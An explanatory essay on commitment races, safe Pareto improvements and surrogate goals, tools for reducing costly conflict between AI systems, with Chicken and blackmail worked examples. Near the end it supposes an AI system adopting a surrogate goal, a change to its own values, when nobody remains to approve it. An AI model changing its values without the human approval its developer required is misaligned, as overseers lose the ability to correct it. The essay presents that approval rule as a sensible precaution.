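Conditional commitments work best when each side can read the other's before its own becomes final. In a commitment race, both sides may commit before either has read the other's commitment. The Boomerang protocol deals with this by making every commitment provisional for a fixed period, such as a minute.

Suppose two drivers in Chicken each register a commitment to go straight, the second a moment after the first. Each commitment becomes final after a delay, during which both drivers can see that the other has committed. Before the delay ends, each driver files a sealed decision to keep or withdraw their commitment. Only the later driver may make that decision depend on the other's, so the later driver can file "withdraw if the other driver keeps theirs". The first driver keeps their commitment and wins 1, and the second withdraws and loses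 1, instead of both losing 10.

The decisions are secret because if drivers could show early that they would never withdraw, a new race would start to show it first. Under the protocol, anyone who learns of a decision before the deadline can cancel the commitment.

If both drivers always register and are equally likely to be first, each averages 0. This is better than the −1/10 of the symmetric equilibrium without a delay, and the same as if nobody could commit. But a driver who is always slower loses 1 every time, and would prefer that nobody could commit. The later driver might also refuse to withdraw, hoping that the first will withdraw instead.

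Being willing to withdraw a demand can invite aggression. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent conflict between AI systems, considers an AI that demands 60% of a resource but will back down if it finds an incompatible demand. Others could exploit this by demanding more, so the AI may prefer an unconditional commitment. The protocol limits this danger by letting only the later party make its commitment conditional in this way.

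It also requires a registry that everyone uses and trusts. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023), Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, several of whom worked for cryptocurrency firms or the Ethereum Foundation, describe what can go wrong on blockchains, where programs already enforce commitments. Whoever orders the transactions can see other people's plans and profit by inserting their own transactions just before or after them. Similarly, a registry operator who could decide which driver was "first" could sell that position.

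### Revising a policy for the unforeseen

A conditional commitment covers only the situations its maker thought of. An updateless agent has the same problem if its prior leaves out a possibility. Open-minded updatelessness lets the agent revise its policy when it conceives of something new. The agent adds the new possibility to its prior, with the probability it would have assigned at the start, and follows the best policy under the enlarged prior. It still doesn't change its policy merely because it learns which possibility is true.

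Imagine an agent whose policy is to refuse any stranger who asks for $100, because it has never thought of counterfactual mugging. It then meets the predictor, who explains the game and says the coin has landed tails. If the agent kept its old policy, it would refuse. An open-minded updateless agent pays, because if it had thought of the game beforehand, it would have considered heads and tails equally likely and decided to pay.

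This flexibility gives other people a reason to suggest possibilities. A swindler could invent a coin toss and claim that the agent would have profited from it, so the agent must also consider how likely it would have thought such lies were. A rival who wants the agent to back down can look for a consideration that the agent missed. It may also be unclear what an agent would have believed about something it had never imagined. Contracts that allow renegotiation after unforeseen events lead to similar arguments about what the parties could have foreseen.

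### Making conflict less costly

Two sides that understand each other perfectly may still make incompatible demands. Reducing the damage from a clash can encourage more clashes. In the symmetric equilibrium of Chicken, for example, changing the payoff for a crash from −10 to −2 raises each driver's probability of committing from 1/10 to 1/2 and lowers their expected payoff from −1/10 to −1/2.

A safe Pareto improvement avoids this by leaving both sides' incentives unchanged. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the parties would have played without it, so they don't have to agree on what would otherwise have happened.

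*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a version of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede. Conceding gives the first driver 8 and the second 0, so the second would always rather swerve than concede. The drivers agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper, and commit to actions and payments that depend on what they wrote.

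| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | New payoffs | How they produce the new payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

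Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Any choice that was better before is still better, so neither driver has a reason to play differently. No outcome is worse for either driver. An agreement to toss a coin for who dares would give each driver 3 on average, so a driver who expected to get 5 would turn it down.

The argument assumes that people play games with the same structure in the same way, an assumption that *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally. But real drivers might be bolder when a crash is less harmful, even if the other payoffs change so that the game keeps the same structure.

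If the second driver cannot concede, payments between the drivers are not enough, because their payoffs already add up to 6 in every outcome except a crash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore bring in an outsider. The drivers promise that if both write "dare", they will both swerve instead of crashing and pay a total of 24 to whoever holds a certificate. This leaves each with −9, the same as in a crash. They sell the certificate in advance and split the proceeds. If the buyer expects each of them to dare one time in six, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, the certificate is worth 24/36, so each driver gains up to 1/3 whatever happens. The drivers should not learn the price until they have played, since it could reveal what the buyer expects them to do.

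Another method is a surrogate goal, which gives a threatener something harmless to threaten. Suppose a blackmailer demands 10 and the target gives in four times in five. If the blackmailer carries out the threat, the target loses 100 and the blackmailer loses 20, so on average the target loses 28 and the blackmailer gains 4. The target could hand its decisions to an agent that also wants a certain wall not to be painted green, and that gives in to threats against the wall just as often. If the blackmailer loses only 19 by painting the wall, it will threaten the wall instead. The target then loses only 8 on average by its original values, and the blackmailer gains 4.2.

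### When agents would accept a safe improvement

An improvement that is safe once everyone has adopted it may still be risky to offer. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk identifies three dangers. The other side may accept and then demand more because conflict has become less harmful. It may refuse and bargain harder against anyone willing to take part. Or the two sides may insist on different improvements, which brings back the original bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, allowing payments made safe improvements much more common but tended to make it harder to agree on one.

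*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that renegotiate when their demands clash. In the Center's illustration, one AI demands half the influence over a successor's values, and another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. If both programs can renegotiate, they still make these demands, but when the demands clash they struggle for control without the device. If either program cannot renegotiate, the other behaves as it originally would have.

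According to the agenda, DiGiovanni and colleagues give conditions under which each side would choose such a program for its own benefit, and under which neither ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. The agents must commit independently, and each must be able to verify what the other would have done in different circumstances. Each must also believe that a party that refuses to renegotiate won't demand more from those who are willing to. This last assumption excludes one kind of punisher. The Center considers it an open question how far these conditions can be relaxed.

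The agenda also proposes tests of whether an agent has raised its demands. To pass one, the agent must demand the same amount whether or not the other side takes part. To pass a stricter one, it must demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part. An agent that demands 60% in either case, but would have demanded only 50% with that knowledge, passes the first test and fails the second. The Center has not settled which test the other side should require.

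Earlier commitments can close off these options. A developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, a sensible precaution against misalignment. But the system then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if a war had killed everyone who could approve it. An agent might also fix its demands before adopting a surrogate goal. If it knows that any threats will target the surrogate, it has little reason to keep those demands modest. The Center therefore thinks surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment.
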